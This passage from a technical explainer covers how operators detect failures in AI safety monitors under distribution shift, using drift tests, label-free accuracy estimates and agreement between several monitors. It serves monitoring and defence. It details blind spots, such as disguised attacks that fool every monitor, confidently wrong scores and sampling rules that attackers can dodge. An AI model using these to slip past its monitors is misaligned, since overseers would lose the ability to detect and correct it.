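For each new item, the main test calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference items with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they will cluster at one end, for instance by multiplying the wealth by 1.5 − p, which pays off when p-values are low. If larger errors made every p-value 0.2, each item would multiply the wealth by 1.3, and a starting wealth of 1 would pass 100 after 18 items.

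When the input test detects a change, the main test starts to reweight the reference items. If a certain kind of input has become twice as common, reference items of that kind count twice as much in the p-value. The main test then raises an alarm only if the errors are larger or smaller than the new mix of inputs would explain. Comparing the two tests also helps to find the cause:

| Input test | Main test | Likely explanation |
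|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Quiet | Harmless change in the inputs |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too different for reweighting to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | The correct answers for the same inputs have changed |

On medical spending survey data, an ordinary betting test raised an unnecessary alarm after a harmless shift, but the weighted test did not. On three datasets where the correct answers changed, the weighted test took an average of 116 to 190 observations to raise an alarm, while an earlier method that tracked errors directly took 537 to 803. The weighted test's false-alarm guarantee depends on accurate weights, and a later version of the paper added an assumption missing from the original proof.

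Accurate weights may be hard to get for text. Leong tried a related kind of reweighting on the four safety classifiers. For three of them, the old and new embeddings were so easy to tell apart that every reference item got the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore did nothing, and it gave no error message. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions fixed this for the two classifiers Leong tried it on, though only for one kind of shift.

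The bigger obstacle is that the main test needs correct answers. An operator has these for canaries and, after a delay, for flags that people have reviewed. On the rest of the traffic, the operator can run only the input test, which can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

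## Estimating the monitor's accuracy from unlabelled traffic

A drift alarm shows that the traffic has changed, but the operator wants to know how often the monitor is now wrong. Several methods estimate this by combining unlabelled traffic with labelled data from before deployment. They can work well on photographs and medical records, where errors are fairly common. They are much less useful when the monitor has to find one dangerous item in a thousand, and no method can work for every kind of change.

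### Why every method needs assumptions

Suppose an operator labels 1,000 items before deployment and finds that 100 are dangerous. The monitor flags 60 of these and 40 harmless items, so it makes 80 errors, an error rate of 8%. A month later it flags 200 of 1,000 unlabelled items. If the operator can see only which items the monitor flags, at least three explanations fit:

| What changed | Caught | Missed | False flags | Error rate | True-positive rate |
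|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | 120 | 36 | 80 | 11.6% | 77% |
| The number of dangerous items | 168 | 112 | 32 | 14.4% | 60% |
| Attackers found a disguise, and harmless items now set off the monitor | 0 | 100 | 200 | 30% | 0% |

In the first row, flagged and passed items are each as likely to be dangerous as before, but the traffic contains more of the kind of item the monitor flags. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. In the second row, dangerous items look the same as before but have become more common, which is *label shift*. The third row is neither kind of shift. Collecting more unlabelled traffic wouldn't help, because the monitor would keep flagging 20% of it under all three explanations.

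Reading the full text of each item would rule out some explanations, but it would not solve the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that working out the accuracy of any given classifier requires assumptions that fully determine how likely each label is for each new input. This holds even for someone who knows everything about the old labelled data and the exact distribution of the new inputs.

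To prove this, suppose two different sets of labels both fit what the person knows. A classifier that contradicts the first set wherever the two differ has a higher error rate if the first set is correct than if the second is. The unlabelled data doesn't show which set is correct, so the person can't estimate that error rate. Someone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier would therefore already know enough to build the best possible one.

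An operator has only one monitor, and an accuracy estimate for it may be right if the method's assumption holds, but the unlabelled data can't confirm that it does. *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes, for example, that if the policy changes but the texts stay the same, comparing old and new inputs gives no information for correcting the estimate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for guarantees that must hold for each class separately, the kind an operator who cares about dangerous items would want.

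### Why overall accuracy is the wrong target

Most of these methods estimate overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the running example of a million items a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, accuracy says almost nothing about detection:

| State of the monitor | Caught | False flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 700 | 9,990 | 98.97% |
| Catches nothing, same false flags | 0 | 9,990 | 98.90% |
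| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 99.90% |

If the monitor missed everything it now catches, its accuracy would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If it stopped flagging altogether, its accuracy would rise, because it would no longer raise false alarms. Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would therefore be a poor way to detect failure.

### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest approach uses the monitor's own confidence. If a monitor flags items that score 0.5 or more, its confidence in a verdict is s for a flagged item and 1 − s for a passed one. Averaging these confidences would give the accuracy if they were well calibrated, but they rarely stay calibrated on new data. Garg and colleagues instead propose *average thresholded confidence*:

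1. Measure the monitor's error rate on labelled data that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence cut-off that puts the same share of those items below it.
3. Estimate the error rate on new traffic as the share of items below that cut-off.

For example, take ten labelled items with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.58

If the monitor got two of them wrong, the cut-off must have two items below it, so 0.75 will do. The two wrong verdicts don't have to be the two least confident ones. The method only needs the number of confident errors to equal the number of unconfident correct verdicts. Now suppose ten new items have these confidences:

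0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.73, 0.69, 0.61, 0.55

Four are below 0.75, so the estimated error rate is 40%.

This method worked better than earlier ones in most of Garg and colleagues' tests. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one version's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On a set of toxic comments, the average error was 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 for the method that uses average confidence. The method did worst when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets. A new attack within a known category of harm is a similar change.

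The method fails when a monitor is confidently wrong. Suppose four of the ten new items are attacks in a new disguise, and the monitor scores each at 0.02. It passes them with a confidence of 0.98, and the method counts all four as correct. Most of Leong's adversarial prompts against DeBERTa would have had this effect. In the simulated drift that Sahoo and colleagues tested, average confidence also stayed fairly high after the ranking collapsed.

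Disguising attacks can even raise the monitor's estimated accuracy. If attacks that used to score near the threshold now score close to zero, the monitor starts missing them, but fewer items fall below the confidence cut-off, so the estimated error rate goes down.

### The suitability filter

An operator may not need an exact accuracy if a test can show that it hasn't fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, describe such a test. It works as follows:

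1. Calculate several signals from the classifier's output for each item, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two classes. Pouget and colleagues use twelve.
2. On labelled data, train a logistic regression that uses these signals to predict the probability that a verdict is correct.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over a separate labelled test set and over the new traffic. Call the averages μ_test and μ_new.
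4. Choose a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and calculate

   t = (μ_new − μ_test + m) / √(v_test/n_test + v_new/n_new)

   where v is the variance of the predicted probabilities and n is the number of items.
5. Declare the classifier suitable if t is high enough, about 1.65 for a 5% error rate with large samples. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

This is called a non-inferiority test. Its default assumption is that accuracy has fallen too far, whereas a drift test's is that nothing has changed. Suppose the averages are 0.95 on the test set and 0.94 on new traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each and a margin of 0.03. With 1,000 items in each sample, t is about 4.5 and the classifier passes. With 50 in each, t is 1.0 and the result is inconclusive. An operator therefore can't get a reassuring result just by collecting too little data.

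Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. The filter never classified the classifier as suitable in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points. It was also right 93.3% of the time on toxic comments, but those tests used only familiar data, so they don't show how well it works on new kinds of text.

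The 5% error rate holds only if the predicted probabilities are as well calibrated on new traffic as on the test set, or if the operator uses a few new labels to correct the margin for the difference. Pouget and colleagues also warn of three limitations that matter for an AI monitor: the filter doesn't handle label shift, it measures only average accuracy, and it doesn't account for deliberate attempts to fool it.

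A linear probe adds another difficulty because it produces only one number per item. The twelve signals would all be functions of that number, so combining them can't reveal an error that doesn't show up in it. With a margin of three percentage points, the monitor in the running example could also miss every dangerous item and still pass. To catch this, the margin would have to be below 0.07 percentage points, and the predicted probabilities would have to be at least that accurate.

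### Disagreement between plausible models

Many different models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this to look for harmful changes. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. *Train.* Build the classifier with a final layer that learns a range of plausible outputs for each item instead of a single one. The average of these gives the official verdict.
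2. *Calibrate.* Take a batch of familiar items, sample many alternative sets of verdicts from that range, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the official verdicts. Repeat this for many batches.
3. *Deploy.* Do the same with an equally large batch of new items. Raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the rates on familiar batches.

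For instance, suppose that in 90% of familiar batches of 50 items, no alternative disagrees with the official verdicts on more than seven items. If an alternative then disagrees on 11 of 50 new items, the alarm goes off. This method doesn't require labels for the new items or access to the original training data.

The next table shows how often D3M detected three changes known to reduce accuracy, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that trains new models to disagree on each new batch.

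| Data | D3M, 10 items | D3M, 20 items | D3M, 50 items | Detectron, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| A new collection of object photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

These averages come from ten runs, and the heart disease results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 items. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also used D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. A version trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. A version trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse on older patients, and D3M detected the change.

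The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M with two classes, and they assume that the correct label for each input hasn't changed. Even the idealised version fails if the alternatives already disagree as much on familiar data as on the new data, because a harmful change is then hardly more likely than chance to set off the alarm. Training a more accurate classifier makes this failure less likely, because it leaves the alternatives less room to disagree on familiar data.

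Disagreement can also cause false alarms, since the official verdicts may be right where the alternatives differ. The team behind the method in the next subsection included Detectron in a comparison on health survey data. Detectron found 98% of the harmful changes, but 60% of its alarms were false.

The main obstacle for an AI monitor is again that dangerous items are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, 95% of batches of 50 items contain nothing dangerous, and a batch of 10,000 contains about ten dangerous items. If an alternative normally disagrees with the official verdicts on 200 items in that larger batch, chance alone moves that number by about 14, so disagreement on all ten dangerous items would be hard to notice.

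The alternatives also share everything except the final layer. If the shared part of the network can't recognise a disguise, all the alternatives will probably miss it. Comparing monitors that different teams built separately partly avoids this problem. D3M also needs a classifier with a special final layer, so an operator could use it for a probe but not for a closed language model prompted as a monitor.

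### A second model that predicts errors

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a sequential test that raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises and limits false alarms however long it runs. The test needs the correct answers for live items. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces those answers with predictions from a second model, trained on labelled data to estimate the size of the first model's errors.

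The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, because the test uses it only to select items that probably have large errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled items have large errors, and the second model selects 80 items, 68 of which have large errors. It has found 68% of the large errors, and 15% of its selections are wrong. The operator chooses the cut-offs to find as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of wrong selections below a limit, such as 20%.

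On live traffic, the test calculates

lower bound = share selected − share wrongly selected in the labelled data − allowance for chance

If the second model now selects 14% of live items, subtracting the 1.2% it wrongly selected in the labelled data leaves 12.8%. In the labelled data, it correctly selected 6.8%. The more sensitive of the paper's two tests raises an alarm if the difference between 12.8% and 6.8% is larger than chance and a chosen tolerance can explain.

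Amoukou and colleagues tried this on thousands of artificial changes to data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The test still found 83% of the changes it would have found with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it found 48% of harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

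The second model can degrade along with the first, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake it makes. If it starts selecting more items that have small errors, false alarms become more likely. The test's guarantee assumes that the share of such wrong selections doesn't rise. That assumption held in only about half of the experiments, though in the others the rise was often less than one percentage point.

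If the second model instead stops recognising large errors, the share of selected items stays flat or falls, and the alarm does not sound. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only false alarms. A missed alarm is the more dangerous outcome for an operator, and a new disguise that fools both models could easily cause one.

An experiment with photographs of faces suggests that the method works best when the second model has trained on the kind of input that the first model gets wrong. The first model did badly on men with blond hair, and Amoukou and colleagues made such photographs more common partway through the stream. The alarm came almost as early as it would have if the true errors had been known. However, the second model had trained on a random part of the same collection, so it could already have learned that the first model struggled with blond men. An operator would have no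 such examples of a new kind of attack to train the second model on.

A second model trained on a random sample of traffic would also learn mostly about false flags, which make up 9,990 of the monitor's 10,290 daily errors in the running example. It would see very few of the missed attacks it needs to learn from.

### When the base rate changes

If only the base rate has changed, the operator can estimate it from the flag rate:

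base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the case at the start of this section, the formula gives (20% − 4.4%) / (60% − 4.4%) = 28%, as in the table's second row. It corrects for the monitor's known errors, while a raw count of flags treats every flag as correct and every pass as safe. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) addresses the same problem in police records and cites a result that such corrections can work even when positives are rare and individual verdicts are poor.

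Label-shift methods assume that the inputs within each class look the same as before, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states explicitly. For a monitor, this means assuming that its true-positive and false-positive rates haven't changed, which is what the operator is trying to find out.

If the true-positive rate halves in the running example, the formula gives a base rate of 0.049%, as if attacks had halved instead. The formula is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate rises from 1% to 1.1% and nothing else changes, the estimated base rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.24%.

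### Reversal

Reversing every score replaces s with 1 − s, so 0.98 becomes 0.02. The confidence is 0.98 either way, so average thresholded confidence gives the same estimate before and after the reversal. The sudden increase in flags would reveal this fault. But a reversal that affects only dangerous items can leave the overall scores unchanged, as in the earlier example of two days with identical overall scores. Any estimate that uses only the scores must be the same for both days.

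*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same limit for a different method, which compares the classes a detector predicts with the classes in its training data. The comparison may not show that the detector is systematically swapping classes if each class's overall share stays the same.

Disagreement might do better when a probe reverses because its training data had two possible explanations, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. If the alternatives included both a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe, they would disagree on every rival and reveal the ambiguity. But D3M samples its alternatives around one trained solution and may never find the other solution. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues did not test it on a case like this.

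### Evidence from safety classifiers

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other fields:

| Method | Data in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | Images, product reviews, toxic comments |
| Suitability filter | Satellite and cell images, toxic comments |
| D3M | Object photographs, tissue slides, patient records |
| Second model that predicts errors | Tables of financial, health and census data, images |

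Toxic comments come closest to what a safety monitor reads. Shire and Kim's test of average thresholded confidence, described earlier, did use safety probes.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) is the most direct test of error prediction on safety classifiers. Sandoval and Topcu train two probes on a classifier's internal activations to predict when its verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. One probe handles only "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing something, and the other only "unsafe" verdicts. This separation keeps false flags from dominating what the system learns about misses. An alarm goes off when low estimates of correctness become unusually common for either kind of verdict.

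In the detection test, Sandoval and Topcu ran the classifier Llama Guard 3 on recorded traffic and mixed in a category of harm that was new to the probes, raising its share of the traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. About 420 items from the new category would have arrived by then. In 90 runs on unchanged traffic, there were 14 false alarms.

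A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100, at a median share of 13.4% and with no false alarms, so the probes gave only slightly earlier warning than a much simpler drift statistic. The probes were better at finding individual mistakes. Across three classifiers and two datasets, reversing the verdicts that the probes flagged as wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. Probes given only the classifier's scores caught far fewer, because many missed items had confident "safe" scores. An operator therefore needs access to the classifier's activations to get most of this benefit.

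Even these probes are far too imprecise to estimate a very low miss rate. Their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, whereas in the running example, dangerous items make up 0.03% of passed traffic when the monitor works and only 0.10% when it catches nothing.

Like drift statistics, these methods are more likely to work where dangerous items are more common, such as in the second stage of a cascade. A complete loss of detection there could lower accuracy by several percentage points. Before relying on an estimate there, the operator can test the method by mixing labelled dangerous items into harmless traffic at several rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. In some mixtures, most of the dangerous items should be attacks that the monitor is known to miss. If the estimated error rate doesn't rise on those mixtures, the operator shouldn't treat a low estimated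 error rate on live traffic as evidence that the monitor is working.

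## Comparing monitors with one another

A second monitor can reveal failures that don't show up in the first monitor's scores. If two monitors give different verdicts on the same item, the operator knows without a label that at least one is wrong. The monitors can come from different models and teams, so they are more likely to disagree when one fails than D3M's alternatives, which share most of one network.

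### Counting joint verdicts

To compare two monitors, the operator needs both verdicts on the same items:

1. Run both monitors on a random sample of traffic from each path. In a cascade, the operator has to send the second stage some items that the first stage passed.
2. Match the verdicts by request identifier. Count the items that both monitors flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged. Count invalid replies separately.
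3. Take a baseline from a period when both monitors were passing their canary tests.
4. Raise an alarm when the counts differ from the baseline by more than chance and normal daily variation can explain.

Suppose a safety classifier and an LLM monitor each catch 70% of dangerous items and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows the counts for a million items. In every row but the last, 1,000 of those items are dangerous.

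| State | Both flag | Only classifier | Only LLM monitor | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 590 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 979,210 | 97.98% | 0.045 |
| Classifier has lost its ranking | 107 | 9,893 | 10,583 | 979,417 | 97.95% | 0.000 |
| Both working, a tenth as many attacks | 149 | 9,920 | 9,920 | 980,011 | 98.02% | 0.005 |

When the classifier loses its ability to rank items, agreement between the two monitors falls by only 0.03 percentage points, because both still pass about 979,000 harmless items. But the number of items they both flag falls by 82%.

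Joint flags also fall when there are fewer attacks, so the operator should compare the two kinds of one-sided flag too. In the middle row, the LLM monitor has 690 more of them than the classifier. By chance alone, this gap would have a standard deviation of only about 143. The last row has no gap. McNemar's test formalizes this comparison by dividing the square of the gap by the total number of one-sided flags. For the middle row, the result is about 23, and by chance alone it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the two monitors normally flag different numbers of items, the operator should test for a change in the gap instead.

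The gap always equals the difference between the two monitors' total flags, so a reversal that leaves those totals unchanged doesn't change the gap. It can still change the number of items that both monitors flag. In the earlier example of two days with identical score distributions, that number would fall from 590 to 107 if an independent LLM monitor worked normally on both days. It would fall less if the LLM monitor also flagged some of the harmless items that the failing monitor had started to flag.

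Joint flags also reveal smaller failures sooner. If the classifier's true-positive rate halves, the change in joint flags reaches three standard errors after about 88,000 items, compared with 777,000 for the classifier's own flag rate. But this advantage depends on the monitors making different mistakes on harmless items. If their false flags have a correlation of 0.3, both monitors flag about 3,000 of the same harmless items a day, and detection takes about 530,000 items.

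### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers often replace raw agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When almost everything is harmless, P_e is close to 1. In the table's first row it is 97.88%, so two working monitors get a kappa of only 0.045, which a common scale calls "slight" agreement.

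Real evaluations have the same problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares how language models and human annotators label rule violations by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one common type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) asked models whether the same answers, presented in six languages, were refusals. One model's verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.00.

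Neither raw agreement nor kappa is enough alone. Raw agreement may be high only because dangerous items are rare, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that chance-corrected measures such as kappa can fall close to zero even when a classifier does well on the rare class. An operator can still watch kappa for changes from its own baseline, but the four counts it is calculated from contain more information.

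The counts should also stay separate for each kind of traffic. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two classifiers judged the same 10,276 samples of model reasoning. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.28 overall but ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 across prompt types.

### Estimating accuracy from three monitors

With three monitors, patterns of agreement can show which monitor has changed and how accurate each one is. Dawid and Skene used this idea in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the correct diagnoses. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough if each test is equally accurate in two populations with different rates of disease.

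Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, give a simple formula. It uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless items that pass. A monitor that flags at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If each verdict is +1 for a flag and −1 for a pass, the covariance between monitors i and j is

c_ij = (1 − b²)(2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

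where a is a monitor's balanced accuracy and b is the share of dangerous items minus the share of harmless ones.

The formula assumes that, among dangerous items and among harmless items, one monitor's errors are unrelated to another's. Their verdicts then vary together only because both depend on whether the item is dangerous. Monitor i's average verdict is 2(2a_i − 1) higher on dangerous items than on harmless ones. If a share p of items is dangerous, and we code harmless items as 0 and dangerous items as 1, the variance of this code is p(1 − p). Multiplying this variance by the two monitors' differences in average verdict gives the formula, since 4p(1 − p) = 1 − b².

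Suppose a classifier, a probe and an LLM monitor have balanced accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and 20% of the sample is dangerous. Then b is −0.6 and 1 − b² is 0.64. The covariances are 0.358 for the classifier and probe, 0.307 for the classifier and LLM monitor, and 0.269 for the probe and LLM monitor. The operator can work backwards from these to the classifier's accuracy:

(2a − 1) × √(1 − b²) = √(0.358 × 0.307 / 0.269) = 0.64

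Dividing by √0.64 = 0.8 gives 2a − 1 = 0.8, so a is 0.90.

This last step requires b. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses a later version of the method to combine classifiers in particle physics, and it also obtains the accuracies for a given value of b. If the operator wrongly assumed that 30% of the sample was dangerous, the classifier's estimated accuracy would be 0.85. The monitors would still be ranked correctly, because b affects all three in the same way.

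An alarm doesn't need b at all, because different failures change the covariances in different ways:

| State | Classifier and probe | Classifier and LLM monitor | Probe and LLM monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 0.358 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| Dangerous share falls to 10% | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.151 |
| LLM monitor's balanced accuracy falls to 0.65 | 0.358 | 0.154 | 0.134 |
| LLM monitor reversed | 0.358 | −0.307 | −0.269 |
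| Classifier and probe reversed | 0.358 | −0.307 | −0.269 |
| All three reversed | 0.358 | 0.307 | 0.269 |

A change in the dangerous share multiplies all three covariances by the same factor, but a failing LLM monitor changes only the two that involve it.

Reversing the LLM monitor makes those two covariances negative, but so does reversing the other two monitors instead. Parisi and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most classifiers are better than random. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to language models that grade other models' answers, similarly relies on the majority. If all three monitors reverse, for instance because they all learned from the same swapped labels, the covariances don't change. A few matched pairs whose correct order is known are enough to show which monitors have reversed.

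With only two monitors, a negative covariance shows that one of them is reversed but not which one. A positive covariance can mean that both work or that both are reversed.

### When dangerous items are rare

At a base rate of 0.1%, 1 − b² is about 0.004, and the three covariances shrink to 0.0022, 0.0019 and 0.0017. If each monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, measuring the smallest covariance with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 290,000 items, compared with about 1,000 in the sample that was 20% dangerous. Probes can easily score that many items, but running an LLM monitor on them may be too expensive.

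Several monitors may also falsely flag the same harmless items, and more data doesn't solve this problem. A correlation of 0.05 between two monitors' false flags adds 0.0020 to their covariance. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is more than the 0.0017 that the probe and LLM monitor get from detecting danger. In the sample with 20% dangerous items, the same correlation adds only 0.0016 to a covariance of 0.269.

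The operator therefore needs a sample with a much higher share of dangerous items than ordinary traffic. Using every item that at least one of the three monitors flagged would badly distort the estimates. This sample leaves out the dangerous items that all three missed. It also leaves out the harmless items that all three correctly passed, which raises each monitor's false-positive rate from 1% in the full traffic to 34% in the sample. Because every harmless item in the sample has at least one flag, false flags that were independent in the full traffic have a correlation of about −0.49 in the sample.

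It is better to select items using information that doesn't come from the monitors being compared, such as the path, the account's history, a keyword search or a separate monitor. But the results then describe only the kind of item that the selection rule picks out. If attackers disguise their requests to avoid the keywords, those requests never enter the sample, and the estimated accuracies can stay high while real detection falls. Keeping the selection rule fixed at least makes results comparable from week to week.

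### An alarm based on logical consistency

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes an alarm that doesn't assume the monitors' errors are independent. The operator sets a minimum accuracy for each class, such as 90% on dangerous items and 90% on harmless ones. Software then checks every possible answer key for the sample to see whether all the monitors could have met these minimums, given their verdicts. If no answer key allows this, at least one monitor has fallen below a minimum. The alarm can't give a false positive as long as a correct answer key exists and the calculation is right.

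*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes a two-class version, which is closest to a monitor that either flags an item or passes it. When the check uses only the total number of flags, it reduces to this rule: if a share p of items is dangerous, a monitor that is right on at least a share x of each class must flag between xp and xp + (1 − x) of all items. The flag rates of two such monitors on the same items therefore can't differ by more than 1 − x, whatever p is. For example, if one monitor flags 35% of a sample and another flags 20%, they can't both be at least 90% accurate on each class.

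Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers from a public benchmark. Two judges, GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better or the two were tied.

| | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The other judge's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
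| Lowest possible score for either judge under this key | 4 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

The last row gives the score of whichever judge does worse on that label, assuming the key fits both judges' verdicts as well as it can.

According to Corrada-Emmanuel, the alarm fires if both judges must be at least 50% correct on every label. A follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the limit at 46%. The published counts support neither figure, because under the answer key in the table, both judges are right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label. The alarm fires only if the requirement is above two-thirds. The key could then contain at most 5, 14 and 4 items with the three labels, for a total of 23 rather than the required 25.

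The corrected example also shows how much the alarm can miss. Measured against human experts' verdicts, one judge was right on only 25% of one label, and the other was right on only 14% of a different label. Both judges had failed the 50% requirement, but an alarm set at 50% would not have gone off.

When the alarm fires, it doesn't show which judge failed. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which can't identify the cause of a fire or put it out. The alarm also never fires when all the judges agree, even if they are all wrong.

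For a monitor of rare events, the alarm is almost useless without more information. In the earlier example where the classifier had lost its ranking, 107 items were flagged by both monitors. If exactly those 107 were dangerous, each monitor would have caught every dangerous item with a false-positive rate of about 1%. Because the alarm cannot rule this out, it does not go off.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge of the base rate. Suppose the operator knows that at least 1,000 items are dangerous. If only 107 items have flags from both monitors, at most one monitor can have caught each of the other 893 dangerous items. The two monitors therefore can't both catch more than about 55% of the dangerous items, and an alarm that requires each to catch 70% goes off. When both monitors work, 590 items have flags from both, the limit is about 80%, and the alarm doesn't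 go off. However, if the monitors share 3,000 false flags, all 1,000 dangerous items could be among the joint flags, so the alarm can't go off whether or not both monitors work.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The main objection to all these comparisons is that monitors may fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for shared errors. Applied to two monitors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, it says that both miss a share

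m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

of dangerous items, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 30%, independent monitors both miss 90 of 1,000 dangerous items. At a correlation of 0.39, they both miss 172, and disagreement exposes only 43% of each monitor's misses instead of 70%.

Kohli (2026) measured the error correlation of 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The earlier formula for discounting paraphrased canaries also applies here. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, known as effective votes. At a correlation of 0.39, nine models are worth about 2.2 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with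 about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Larger panels do little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from 32 models on similar tasks, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 from 21 judge configurations that checked product data.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models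 Help?* (2026) found 17 of 330 maths problems that all 67 tested models got wrong, about twice the number predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise failures.

Correlated errors also make the covariance method overestimate the monitors' balanced accuracy. Suppose the three monitors in the earlier example each have a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 within each class. The method then estimates their balanced accuracies as 0.93, 0.89 and 0.85, instead of the true values of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

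Three monitors can't reveal shared errors, because three accuracies can explain their three covariances. Four monitors allow a partial check. If their errors are independent, the covariance products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must all be equal, and two monitors with the same blind spots will usually make them unequal. Parisi and colleagues show that a small group of classifiers following its own target affects the covariances in a similar way. But if all the monitors share a weakness to the same degree, their common error can be mistaken for the truth.

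*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges instead of assuming they are independent. This may improve estimates where judges sometimes disagree, but unanimous wrong verdicts still look the same as unanimous right ones.

The objection is weaker for failures that usually affect only one monitor, such as a missing path, a flipped sign or a bad model update, because comparison with a separate monitor has a good chance of revealing them. The baseline already includes correlation in ordinary errors. A new disguise that fools every monitor is much harder to detect, because the monitors' joint verdicts look the same as they would if attacks had become less common.

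### Choosing monitors that fail differently

The usual advice is to use models from different companies. The evidence suggests that this helps only a little:

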